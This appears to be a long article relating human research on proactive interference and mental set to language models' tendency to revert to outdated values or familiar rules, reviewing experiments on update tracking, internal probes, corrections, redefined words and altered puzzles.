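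In a simpler test, an adult asks a child to sort pictures by colour, then tells the child to sort them by shape instead. Many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. In 1996 Philip Zelazo and colleagues found that such children could often answer questions about the new rule correctly and still not follow it. Crooks and McNeil note that the number of cards the children had sorted by the old rule made no difference, unlike the amount of practice in the jar experiment. Researchers have also adapted tests of mental set and rule change for language models.

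### Rules learned from instructions

Behavioural psychologists have found that people who were told a rule often adjust their behaviour less when the consequences change than people who learned it by trial and error. They call this insensitivity to contingencies, the relations between what a person does and what follows.

In *Instructions, multiple schedules, and extinction* (Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues, 1986), college students pressed a button for points. The task alternated between periods that rewarded fast pressing and periods that rewarded slow pressing, and later the points stopped altogether. Some students were told how fast to press, and others had to work it out. Students could learn the right speeds either way. But when the points stopped, the students who adjusted were those whose earlier pattern of pressing could not have come from the instructions. So people who behave the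 same way while a rule works may respond differently when it stops working.

One reason people miss a better method is that following instructions narrows what they try. Someone who always presses a button quickly never finds out that slow pressing has started to earn rewards. People may also follow an instruction because they think the experimenter wants them to. Both reasons appear in *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies*. The experimenters told some participants that one elaborate formula would solve all six water jar problems. These participants worked quickly but missed the simpler solutions to the last three. They expected fewer alternatives than the other participants did, and more of them reported doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. They also said they kept the formula for speed and convenience.

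The insensitivity isn't inevitable, and it tends to be weaker when the new task is simple or when people have already found that following instructions can leave them worse off. Experience with a variety of instructions and reward schedules also reduces it.

### Old responses in old settings

An old response may disappear in one place and return in another, an effect that researchers on animal learning call renewal. In a typical experiment, a rat learns in one box that a tone comes before a shock. The researchers then play the tone without the shock in a different box until the rat stops showing fear, a procedure called extinction. When the rat hears the tone back in the first box, the fear returns, although the rat has received no more shocks. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported this effect in 1979.

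Renewal shows that extinction leaves at least part of the original learning in place. Bouton explains this by proposing that the tone now has two meanings, and that the setting determines which one the animal retrieves. He also argues that the second meaning depends more on the setting than the first does. The evidence is that fear often returns in a third box, where the rat has learned nothing about the tone. If both meanings depended equally on the setting, the new box would favour neither.

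Spontaneous recovery may work in the same way. Bouton treats the passage of time as a change of setting, so an old response returns after a delay for the same reason it returns in another box. This resembles the account of human recall in which the learner's setting gradually drifts. A programmer might show renewal by using `map` reliably in a new project but typing `applymap` again after opening an old one.

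### When keeping the old method is reasonable

Mental set resembles interference in memory because in both, something familiar comes to mind first and makes an alternative harder to reach. The chess players were able to find the three-move win, since they found it once the bishop had moved. Bilalić and colleagues compare this to an effect in recall. People who see the names of some American states before trying to name them all recall fewer than people who see none.

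But B − A − 2C still solves a critical jar problem, so using it is not an intrusion as memory experiments define the term, unlike saying "rent" when the test asks for "lease". Many jar participants had also never learned the short method, so they had to discover it rather than recall it. Extra time also seems to matter more here. Underwood's longer answering period did little to help people recall word lists, whereas Rokeach's participants switched methods more often when they had time to think. The chess players had all the time they wanted, but many stopped searching within ten seconds because they had already found a checkmate.

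Stopping early can be sensible. Shulman pointed out that someone who has practised the long jar method can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably take longer to discover the short one. Searching saves time overall only if

n × p × s > t

where n is the number of similar problems still to come, p is the chance of finding a shorter method, s is the time it would save on each problem and t is the time spent searching. If a search takes 20 seconds, has an even chance of success and would save 5 seconds per problem, it pays off only with more than eight problems to come. Luchins's standard series had five left after the practice.

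This argument doesn't excuse failure on the extinction problem, where the old method gives the wrong amount. It also doesn't excuse typing `applymap` now that pandas has removed the name, though programmers had little to gain from switching right away while the old name still worked.

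## From human findings to predictions about models

An experiment on people can help predict what a language model will do only if people and models are alike in some relevant way. One similarity is mathematical. In several theories of memory, an item's chance of coming to mind is its share of a total, and the attention a model gives to a line of its prompt is also a share of a total.

### The ratio rule

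The earlier calculation with "rent" and "lease" used Search of Associative Memory. In this theory, Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, divide recall into two steps. The person first samples a memory, then tries to recover enough of it to say the word. With cue Q, the chance of sampling item i is

P(i) = S(Q, i) / Σⱼ S(Q, j)

Here S(Q, i) is the strength of the link from cue Q to item i, and the sum runs over all the items that could come to mind. Strength grows in proportion to how long the person rehearsed the item. Sampling depends only on relative strength, so doubling every strength doesn't change the sampling probabilities. Recovery depends on absolute strength, so a person may sample a weak memory and still fail to produce the word.

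People usually have several cues at once, and the theory multiplies an item's strengths across them before working out the shares. In the earlier example, "house" has a strength of 3 for "rent" and 1 for "lease", so "lease" gets a quarter share. If the experimenter prints both the second list and the test on blue paper, the colour becomes another cue. If its strength is 9 for "lease" and 1 for "rent", the products are 9 for "lease" and 3 for "rent", so "lease" comes up three quarters of the time.

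Attention weights follow the same rule, with exp(sⱼ) in place of strength. The product rule also carries over, because adding to a score multiplies its exponential. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) compares attention with an account of human recall in which the formula is already exponential. In that account, each item's score measures how well the setting in which the person learned it matches the present one.

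Some researchers use attention as a model of human reading. People read a verb more slowly when two earlier nouns both look like its subject. According to *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025), the spread of a model's attention over earlier words can measure this interference.

### How old values add up

By the earlier formula, a current value that outscores each of n old values by a margin d gets exp(d) / (exp(d) + n) of the attention. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a simplified one-layer model. The table shows the current value's share for a margin of 2 and the margin required to keep that share at 90 per cent.

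| Old values | Current value's share when d = 2 | Margin needed for a 90 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 42% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.8 |

A margin that is more than large enough against one old value is far too small against a hundred, even though the current value hasn't changed. But the margin needs to grow by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of old values, so training might well teach a model to increase it enough.

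The simplified model assumes that the chance of giving a value equals the attention on it. In human recall, a person who samples the wrong word can reject it and try again. If each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of bringing up the right word, four attempts will bring it up at least once 68 per cent of the time. An attention operation, by contrast, mixes information from all the values in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering gets more passes, which may give it something like a second attempt.

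### A rule from training against a rule in the prompt

The attention formula covers old and new values that are both in the prompt. An old rule in the weights isn't a line of text that competes for attention, so this case needs a different calculation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, provides one:

odds for the new rule after m examples = prior odds × Lᵐ

The prior odds are the odds before the model reads any examples, and L is how many times more probable each example is under the new rule than under the old one. Suppose the prior odds are 1000 to 1 for the old rule and L is 2. After five examples, the new rule's probability is only 3 per cent. Ten examples bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1024, and fourteen bring the probability to 94 per cent. A user who gave up after five examples would wrongly conclude that examples don't work.

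Real models show similar curves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a personality it normally avoids, such as a psychopathic one. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way barely moved at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. They also shifted the model's internal activity towards or away from the personality, which moved the curve as a change in prior odds would. Their formula, fitted to some of these shifts, predicted the probabilities for the others with an average correlation of 0.98. They found a similar pattern in a task closer to a rule change, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings.

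In their formula, though, each further example adds less evidence than the one before:

log odds for the new rule = b + γN^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how fast the growth of the evidence slows. When α is zero, this is the ordinary Bayesian calculation. If α were 0.5 and the first example still favoured the new rule 2 to 1, reaching even odds would take about 100 examples instead of ten. The number also depends on the model, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a personality. Since Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior odds from the model's answers, their results support the shape of the curve but don't show where the prior comes from.

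Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how models respond when the evidence changes. Their prompts listed 100 coin flips, with a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first 50 and a 25 per cent chance for the rest. Ordinary Bayesian updating weights every flip equally, so it adjusts slowly. A version that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor with each new flip fitted the models' predictions better. The factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight small models.

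Even with a factor of 0.91, all the flips together never count for more than about 11 flips at full weight. By this account, 500 old examples should hold a model back hardly more than 50 would. In the attention formula with a fixed margin, by contrast, old values keep adding up. Coin flips may be a special case, because a new flip doesn't replace an earlier one as a new value does. But Gupta and colleagues also found no relation between the attention a stretch of flips received and the quality of the model's estimate. Attention weights alone may therefore be a poor guide to what a model has learned from its prompt.

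### Seven predictions

1. The more a model has learned of the old rule, the more often it reverts. In a 1949 experiment by Underwood, people learned a second list until they could give six of its eight answers. They later forgot more of it if they had practised the first list for longer, a result that Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, reproduce with the ratio rule. The prediction applies whether the old rule is in the prompt, the pretraining text or earlier fine-tuning data. It fails if reversion stays flat as old examples multiply while exposure to the new rule stays the same. One flat result wouldn't settle the matter, since Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect of extra practice in people.

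2. Most of the extra errors are intrusions. Kliegl and Bäuml report that people who have studied earlier lists produce more words from those lists when they try to recall the latest one. This is easiest to test when both rules are in the prompt, because the experimenter then knows every old value. Intrusions may make up a larger share of errors in models than in people, who often leave a blank. Wrong answers that match no old value would count against the prediction, as would equally frequent errors in prompts of the same length without updates.

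3. A model that reverts often still has the new rule. Tulving and Pearlstone's students recalled many more words once they saw the category names, and *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) argues more generally that interference at retrieval limits human memory more than erasure does. For a rule in the prompt, the question is whether the model's internal activity still carries it when the model gives the old answer. For a fine-tuned rule, a simple test is to ask for it directly. A model might correctly state that `map` has replaced `applymap` and then write `applymap`, much like the three-year-olds who could answer questions about the new sorting rule but not follow it. If neither direct questions nor measurements of internal activity reveal the new rule, the model has probably lost it or never learned it.

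4. Making the new material different in kind reduces reversion. People's recall recovers when the words switch from fruits to professions, and the product rule explains why an additional cue can help so much. The prediction applies to prompts, where a user could put current values under their own heading or in another format, and to fine-tuning data with a distinctive marker. The cue has to be present at the test as well. If a heading used for old and new values alike helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from telling them apart.

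5. The old rule returns when the setting changes or the model learns something else. The human evidence is the spontaneous recovery that Briggs found, while the evidence for renewal comes mainly from animals. The prediction applies mainly to fine-tuned models, which might use `map` in code like the fine-tuning examples and `applymap` elsewhere. Waiting can't bring the old rule back, because a model's weights don't change between training runs, but further training on other material might. To count as support, reversion has to rise more than errors on comparable tasks that have no old rule.

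6. An old method persists most when it still partly works. Chess players, for example, rejected familiar blunders but often settled for a familiar move that was merely good. A model with the new pandas documentation in its prompt should likewise use `applymap` more often for versions that still accept it than for version 3.0.0, which doesn't. This doesn't follow from the ratio rule, which takes no account of whether an answer works. It does follow from Bayes' rule if the model can run its code and see the result. When both names work, a successful run favours neither, but an error is strong evidence against the old one. The prediction fails if seeing the old method fail makes no difference.

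7. Telling a model to disregard the old rule helps. In experiments on directed forgetting, Kliegl and Bäuml explain, people study one list, hear that they can forget it, and then study another. They recall less of the first list and more of the second than people who were told to remember both. The prediction applies most directly to prompts that still contain the old material. There are reasons to doubt it. An instruction that repeats the old name adds one more old item to the prompt, and Gupta and colleagues found that models without training in following instructions largely ignored a sentence stating how often a coin lands heads, though they did learn from example flips. If the instruction works no better than a neutral sentence of the same length, the prediction fails.

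### The weakest assumptions

The weakest assumption is that a rule's frequency in the training text measures how strongly the model has learned it. Prediction 1 depends on this assumption for any rule learned in pretraining, just as Search of Associative Memory depends on rehearsal time as a measure of memory strength.

There is good evidence that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports this pattern in every language tested. *LMEnt* (2025) also finds better recall of frequent facts, but concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may matter too.

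Recalling a fact is also different from holding on to it when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests an earlier claim that models rely more on memorised answers about countries that appear often in their training data. Several models didn't fit this pattern, and in the largest one tested, Qwen3-32B, the correlation was about zero. The test measured how often each country's name appears in general text, which is a rough stand-in for its frequency in the training data.

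The ratio rule depends on how strongly a particular cue is associated with each name, so total counts can mislead. Python has a built-in function called `map`, so a model may have seen that name far more often than `applymap` and still be more likely to use `applymap` for changing every cell of a table. Repetition also has diminishing returns, because training adjusts the weights less once the model already predicts a token well. Strong priors may also have sources other than frequency. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes that models also favour simpler solutions, in which case a simple new rule could displace a common but complicated old one more easily than we would expect from counts alone.

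The assumption that more text in a prompt acts like a longer delay for a person is also weak. In *Memory vs. Context?*, unrelated text made some models up to 39 percentage points less likely to answer from the prompt, as though the memorised answer had recovered, but made others up to 23 points more likely to do so.

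## Values updated within one prompt

Experiments in which the prompt contains both the old values and the new one bear on the first three predictions.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". The full test had 46 keys, each naming a category, and every key took between 3 and 400 values in turn. Updates to different keys were randomly mixed. The prompt then asked for the last value of every key, and the score was the share of the 46 answers that were correct.

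Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 updates to 40 reduced it about as much as going from 40 to 400. The ratio formula with a fixed margin gives a similar curve over its middle range. Accuracy declined in every model, from one with 0.6 billion weights to one with more than 600 billion. At 400 updates per key, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized models got nothing right. The tests ended in May 2025, so they include none of the leading models of late 2026.

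### More text or more old values

More updates also make the prompt longer. Giving each of 46 keys 400 values takes 18,400 updates. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 125 or 350 updates per key and varied only how many of the 46 keys they asked about. Accuracy again fell with the logarithm of the number of keys queried. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5 per cent when asked about all 46.

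Length can't explain that drop, and neither can the number of old values per key, which didn't change. The model had little trouble with two keys that each had over a hundred old values. The drop came from having to report so many current values at once, which may resemble output interference in people.

Longer values also lower accuracy. With 20 updates per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten brought every model below 40 per cent. Wang and Sun conclude that updates, keys and value length all draw on a single limited capacity, like human working memory. The curves look alike, but several separate limits could also produce similar curves.

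The order of the updates also matters. When Wang and Sun listed all the values of one key before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then fell to almost zero. *PI-LLM Bench*, the web page where Wang and Sun share their test data under the account giantfish-fly, reports that most models with fewer than 600 billion weights failed after 50 to 100 updates per key in this order. A random mixture is often easier because it leaves most of the last values near the end of the prompt. In the block order, the last value of the first key has 45 other blocks after it, so distance may be part of the problem.

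Guo and colleagues separated the effect of prompt length from that of old values more cleanly. Their simplest test gives one variable a series of values, with unrelated lines in between, and asks for the current one. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91 per cent of the time in 20-line prompts and 70 per cent in 80-line prompts. With eight, it was right 51 per cent of the time at 20 lines and 38 per cent at 80. Without old values it was nearly perfect at every length, so extra text reduced accuracy only when there were old values to confuse with the current one. Larger models failed only after more updates. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o was wrong on 7 of 50 prompts and Qwen2.5-72B on 11, while both correctly answered every 320-line prompt without updates.

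Another test used dialogues of 384 exchanges in which a record, such as a storage bin or a delivery route, received up to 256 identifiers before its current one. In one control, similar to the A-B, C-D control in memory experiments, the same number of updates went to a different record. The table shows the results for 256 old identifiers, out of 36 prompts of each kind.

| Model | How it answered | Current value | Old value | Correct in the control |
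|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | directly | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | directly | 3 | 31 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | after a sentence of reasoning | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | after longer reasoning | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | after longer reasoning | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | after longer reasoning | 36 | 0 | 36 |

For Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, this strongly supports prediction 1, that more exposure to the old rule leads to more reversion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at any load from 4 to 256 old values, so the prediction fails for them on this task unless they start making errors beyond 256.

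### Model size and written reasoning

Wang and Sun summarised each model's resistance to interference as the area under its accuracy curve. Across 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better, while the maximum prompt length a model accepts made no reliable difference. Size and maximum prompt length together accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation between models. Some of the rest may depend on how much of a model is active at a time, since models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token did no better than ordinary models of the same total size, and often did worse.

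The evidence on model size is mixed, however. According to *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026), *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* found no correlation between size and resistance to proactive interference across 39 models.

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati studied how storing a model's weights less precisely affects its recall of updated values. Many people run open models in a compressed form, with 4 bits for each weight instead of 16, to save memory. The prompts repeatedly changed one fact about a person, such as their mood or occupation, and asked for the latest value. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompts and made their main comparison where the model was neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. Compression lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 68.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B with 64 updates, from 44.0 to 37.4 per cent for Mistral-7B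 with 16, and from 61.8 to 54.0 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini with 8. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy changed by only one to three points, and Phi's even rose, so an ordinary benchmark could easily miss the effect.

As the number of updates grew, the accuracy lost to compression increased when the values were words and decreased when they were numbers, such as temperatures or stock prices. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that coarser weights blur the differences between similar words. They point out that, with compression, old values rose from 21.5 to 24.6 per cent of all answers to the word questions. But old values made up at least 99.8 per cent of the errors with or without compression, so this rise is just the fall in accuracy measured another way. Testing the explanation would require measuring how distinct the model's internal representations of the words are.

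In 2025, Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason before answering, and only one of the reasoning versions did better. Most of the reasoning versions couldn't handle more than about 100 updates because they reached their output limit. When the researchers asked models to locate the answer before giving it, the models correctly placed it at the end of the stream, but their answers were no more accurate.

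GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before giving their 36 correct answers, while GPT-4o gave 4 after a single sentence of reasoning. This suggests that longer reasoning now helps, but the newer models also differ in size and training, and Guo and colleagues didn't test them with reasoning turned off. One sentence of reasoning did improve Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on prompts with only two to eight old values, while a larger output allowance without reasoning didn't.

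On the web page for Wang and Sun's data, giantfish-fly reports that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same decline as older models, but gives no figures. This doesn't contradict the perfect scores in the table, because those prompts asked for a single value and Wang and Sun's ask for up to 46. The only result for a still newer model comes from Guo and colleagues, who had GPT-6 Astra check the answer key for 50 of their shorter dialogues. It gave the current value every time, but those dialogues contained at most four old values, so the result is little evidence about how the model handles many old values.

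### Which wrong answers models give

Prediction 2 was that most of the extra errors would be intrusions. In the simplest test by Guo and colleagues, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the variable in question, and the other two came from elsewhere in the prompt. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, all of which were old values too.

The share of errors that match an old value is much lower in other tasks. Guo and colleagues also examined two benchmarks by other researchers, BABILong and Entity Tracking, in which the state of a person or a box changes as the text goes on. An earlier state of the right item matched 1.4 per cent of the errors in BABILong and 25.9 per cent in Entity Tracking. These tasks allow many more kinds of error than a list of updates to one variable, where few wrong answers are plausible besides the old values.

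The question format also affects how often a model reverts to old values. On a test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70 per cent both when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82 per cent of its errors when it wrote its own answers, but only 29 per cent when it chose from a list. A researcher who used only multiple choice would therefore underestimate how often the model reverts to an old value when it answers freely.

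Researchers disagree about which old values intrude. Guo and colleagues found that recent ones did. In their tests with eight old values, 44 per cent of the intrusions were the value just before the current one, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from a random choice among the eight, and none were the first value. With 64 old values, each of GPT-4o's seven errors was one of the last two. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* instead reports that models favour the earliest values.

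Wang and Sun found both patterns, depending on the load. With few updates per key, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they spread to much earlier values. At the highest loads, many answers had never appeared in the prompt, and many of the rest came from the first few updates. Load could therefore explain much of the disagreement, because Guo and colleagues traced intrusions in prompts that asked for one variable with at most 64 old values. It can't explain everything, though, because invented answers were common in Wang and Sun's hardest prompts but made up less than 1 per cent in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*.

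### Reading the current value inside the model

Prediction 3 was that when a model reverts to an old rule, it often still has the new one. Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes their preferences about food, music or ways of learning.

They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to work out the current value from the model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe gave each of 21 possible values a probability:

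probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers describing the activity in the model's last layer, W and b are learned from dialogues with known answers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, as it does in attention. The researchers tested the probe only on dialogues it hadn't trained on. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 82 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled answers assigned it only 3 to 6 per cent.

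The current value was slightly harder to read when the model was wrong, by about 7 percentage points. The probe shows only that a classifier trained to find the information can do so, and the model itself may be unable to use it. Still, the result shows that these two models do not usually lose the current value before answering. A much smaller model, Pythia-160M, came closer to losing it. When it gave old values, the average probability of the current value had dropped from 81 per cent right after the update to 35 per cent at the question, compared with at most about 22 per cent for shuffled answers.

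If the current value is still there, something else must favour the old one. Guo and colleagues measured how the model divided its attention just before answering:

old share = attention on old values / (attention on old values + attention on the current value)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Conflicting updates drew attention towards earlier values in all five models with reliable controls, even when the answer was right, but the link between this attention and errors is clear only in Qwen.

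To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong and made a twin of each that it got right. The twin had the same values in the same places, but its earlier lines named other variables, so those values no longer competed. They then copied one part of the model's activity from the successful run into the failed one. The measure was the gap between the model's scores for the current and the old answer:

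recovery = 100 × (gap after copying − gap in failed run) / (gap in successful run − gap in failed run)

Copying the activity in the late layers recovered 78 per cent of the gap, while copying it in the early and middle layers recovered nothing, so the model seems to select the wrong value late. The researchers also copied the "keys", the part of each position's activity that attention matches against the question. Copying the keys of the old values recovered 49 per cent, but copying the key of the current value made matters worse. The lines with old values evidently compete by matching the question. This is unsurprising because they name the right variable, but the experiment doesn't explain why a more recent line with the same name isn't chosen instead.

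Text that comes after the update can also change the outcome. In Pythia-160M, copying the update's key from a successful run corrected 93 per cent of failures when the question came straight after the update. It corrected only 9 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between the update and the question.

Evidence from other models also suggests that the original statements continue to have an influence. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes an experiment on eight models that prevented all later text from attending to the place where a dialogue introduced a value. Accuracy fell from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent, but blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. Replacing the value at that place changed which value the models preferred.

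So Prediction 3 holds for two medium-sized models. Nobody has made these measurements in GPT-5 or Claude, because they require access to a model's internal activity.

### Mentions and corrections of old values

In half of the 1,200 preference dialogues, the user changes a value and later says they are "still thinking about" an old one. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 85 per cent of these dialogues, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But many people would also take such a remark as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded it to make clear that the old choice was no longer current, the rate fell to 26 per cent. When they replaced it with neutral text, the rate was 17 per cent. Most of the original effect therefore came from the ambiguous wording, though a clearly outdated mention still raised the rate somewhat.

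In another comparison, every dialogue contained the same clearly outdated mention, and the researchers moved it closer to the question without changing any other update. This raised Qwen's rate of old values from 15 to 37 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

The old value can also keep some influence after a single correction. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured the probability of each day after the words "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday instead, so the prompt still mentioned Thursday once.

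In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement multiplied the odds of the old value, "Thursday", by about 1.8 to 10 compared with the control (a rise in log odds of 0.6 to 2.3 nats, or natural-log units). This needn't produce a wrong answer. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 in the control, a tenfold rise makes them 1 to 100, and the model will still nearly always say Monday. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, where the correction made the old value less likely than in the control.

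Ding then blocked attention between parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. In most of the models, stopping the answer from attending to the old statement made no difference, but stopping all later text from attending to it removed the old value's influence. The old value therefore reached the answer through later words, including the correction. In three models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the answer drew on the old statement directly.

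This may explain why Guo and colleagues got different attention results for Qwen and Llama. They measured attention only at the point of answering, so they would have missed an old value that had already passed into later text. In Ding's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received the old value by this indirect route. The match is only suggestive, because Guo and colleagues used the instruction-trained Qwen, the one model in which Ding found no pull.

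### Long logs of dependent changes

Current models can often handle revised instructions when they have time to reason. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 booking and scheduling tasks in which up to 96 instructions set, changed or withdrew requirements. Each model found the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format, and in none of them did a model clearly choose a plan based on old requirements.

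The same researchers found a task that leading models often fail. In one version, a warehouse has 16 slots with a parcel in each. Each line of a log describes moving parcels around a cycle of two, three or four slots, but some lines describe cancelled operations or trials and have no effect. After 2,048 operations, the model has to say which parcel is in one of the slots. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18. Opus named the wrong parcel on 13 of the others and reached its output limit on 9. When the prompt gave the final contents of the slots instead of the log, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

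These errors are weaker evidence of proactive interference than the errors with simple updates. In the simpler tests, the model can copy the current value from the prompt, but here it has to work out the slot's final contents from the log. All 13 wrong parcels had been in the slot earlier, but this proves little because the parcels move so often that nearly every one of the 16 will have been in every slot at some point.

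One of Opus's failures shows that an error can arise without interference from an old value. The model traced the parcel backwards through the log and got 210 moves right, then misread one cycle and followed the wrong slot from there. Even a model that gets each move right 99.7 per cent of the time will complete 200 moves without a mistake only 55 per cent of the time.

The length of the chain can't be the whole explanation, however. In a small trial, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four logs in their original form but got all four right when the researchers cancelled the operations that didn't affect the answer and kept every necessary move. They began a larger version but ran out of credit after 18 responses, all correct. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the relevant moves among many similar ones that also took effect.

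## When a prompt contradicts a familiar rule

Researchers can't count or move the old rules a model learned in training, as they can with old values in a prompt. So they start with something that models have certainly learned, such as the usual meaning of a word or a famous puzzle, and write a prompt that contradicts it.

Well-known tests of this kind date from 2023. Jerry Wei and colleagues showed models examples with swapped labels, and large models adopted these labels more readily than small ones. Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues described models as "fixated by red herrings" in puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect. Newer models have since replaced the models both groups tested.

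### A new meaning for "doctor"

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses short prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning. In one, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". Wang modelled the design on the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue.

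The measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

margin = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = margin with the neutral word − margin with "doctor"

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin was 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor". At 8.0, "forest" is still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so the model would almost never choose wrongly between them. But the familiar meaning reduced the ratio by a factor of more than 5,000, and a test that counted only right answers would not detect this reduction.

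Average interference ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats across all 11 open models, which have 1 to 9 billion weights. The familiar meaning therefore multiplied the odds of the old answer by roughly 4 to 15. This is similar to the effect that Ding measured from a single corrected statement in the prompt. About a fifth of the individual comparisons showed no interference or showed the opposite effect.

Interference averaged 3.2 nats in prompts that presented the new meaning as a rule of a game and 1.8 nats in those that presented it as a technical convention. Interference was largest for arbitrary changes, such as "apple means river", and smallest for opposites, such as "small means big". The prompts with opposites also called for a synonym instead of a related word, so the type of change may not explain the whole difference.

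Prediction 1 was that a model reverts more often the better it has learned the old rule. To measure this learning, Wang asked each model for a word related to "doctor" without any glossary and recorded how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest", rather than relying on frequency in the training text. Each extra nat of preference was associated with 0.11 nats more interference, after allowing for word frequency, prompt wording, model size and several other differences. The relationship is shallow, since a preference ten nats stronger, or about 22,000 times greater in odds, was associated with only about a threefold rise in the odds of the old answer. For opposites, Wang found no clear relationship.

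To see what would undo the interference, Wang copied internal activity from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one, much as Guo and colleagues did with updated values. Wang ran this experiment on five models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using only the prompts with opposites. Copying the activity at three places (the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored 92 to 106 per cent of the lost margin.

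The two prompts differ in the first and third places, so copying activity there partly amounts to replacing the word. Copying at the new meaning is more informative because that word is the same in both prompts. When Wang took the activity there from a prompt about a different pair of words, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin was worse than with no copying. The old answer's score dropped either way, but the new answer's score fell far more when the activity came from the wrong prompt. Weakening an old answer is therefore not enough to restore the new one. However, the copied activity usually came from a prompt with a different new meaning, so it may have brought in the wrong word.

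### Famous puzzles with one condition changed

A famous puzzle can bring a whole method to mind, as the practice problems did in Luchins's jar experiments. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made such puzzles trivial in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. In Fibonacci's puzzle, the solver must work out how many rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt stated that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

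The researchers wanted to know whether a model had misunderstood a condition or had understood it and then ignored it. They had another model read the beginning of each answer and judge whether it showed an understanding of the altered condition. The table gives results on 80 altered puzzles for four models that can answer with or without reasoning.

| Model | Correct, no reasoning | Correct, reasoning | Took in the condition, no reasoning | Took in the condition, reasoning |
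|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
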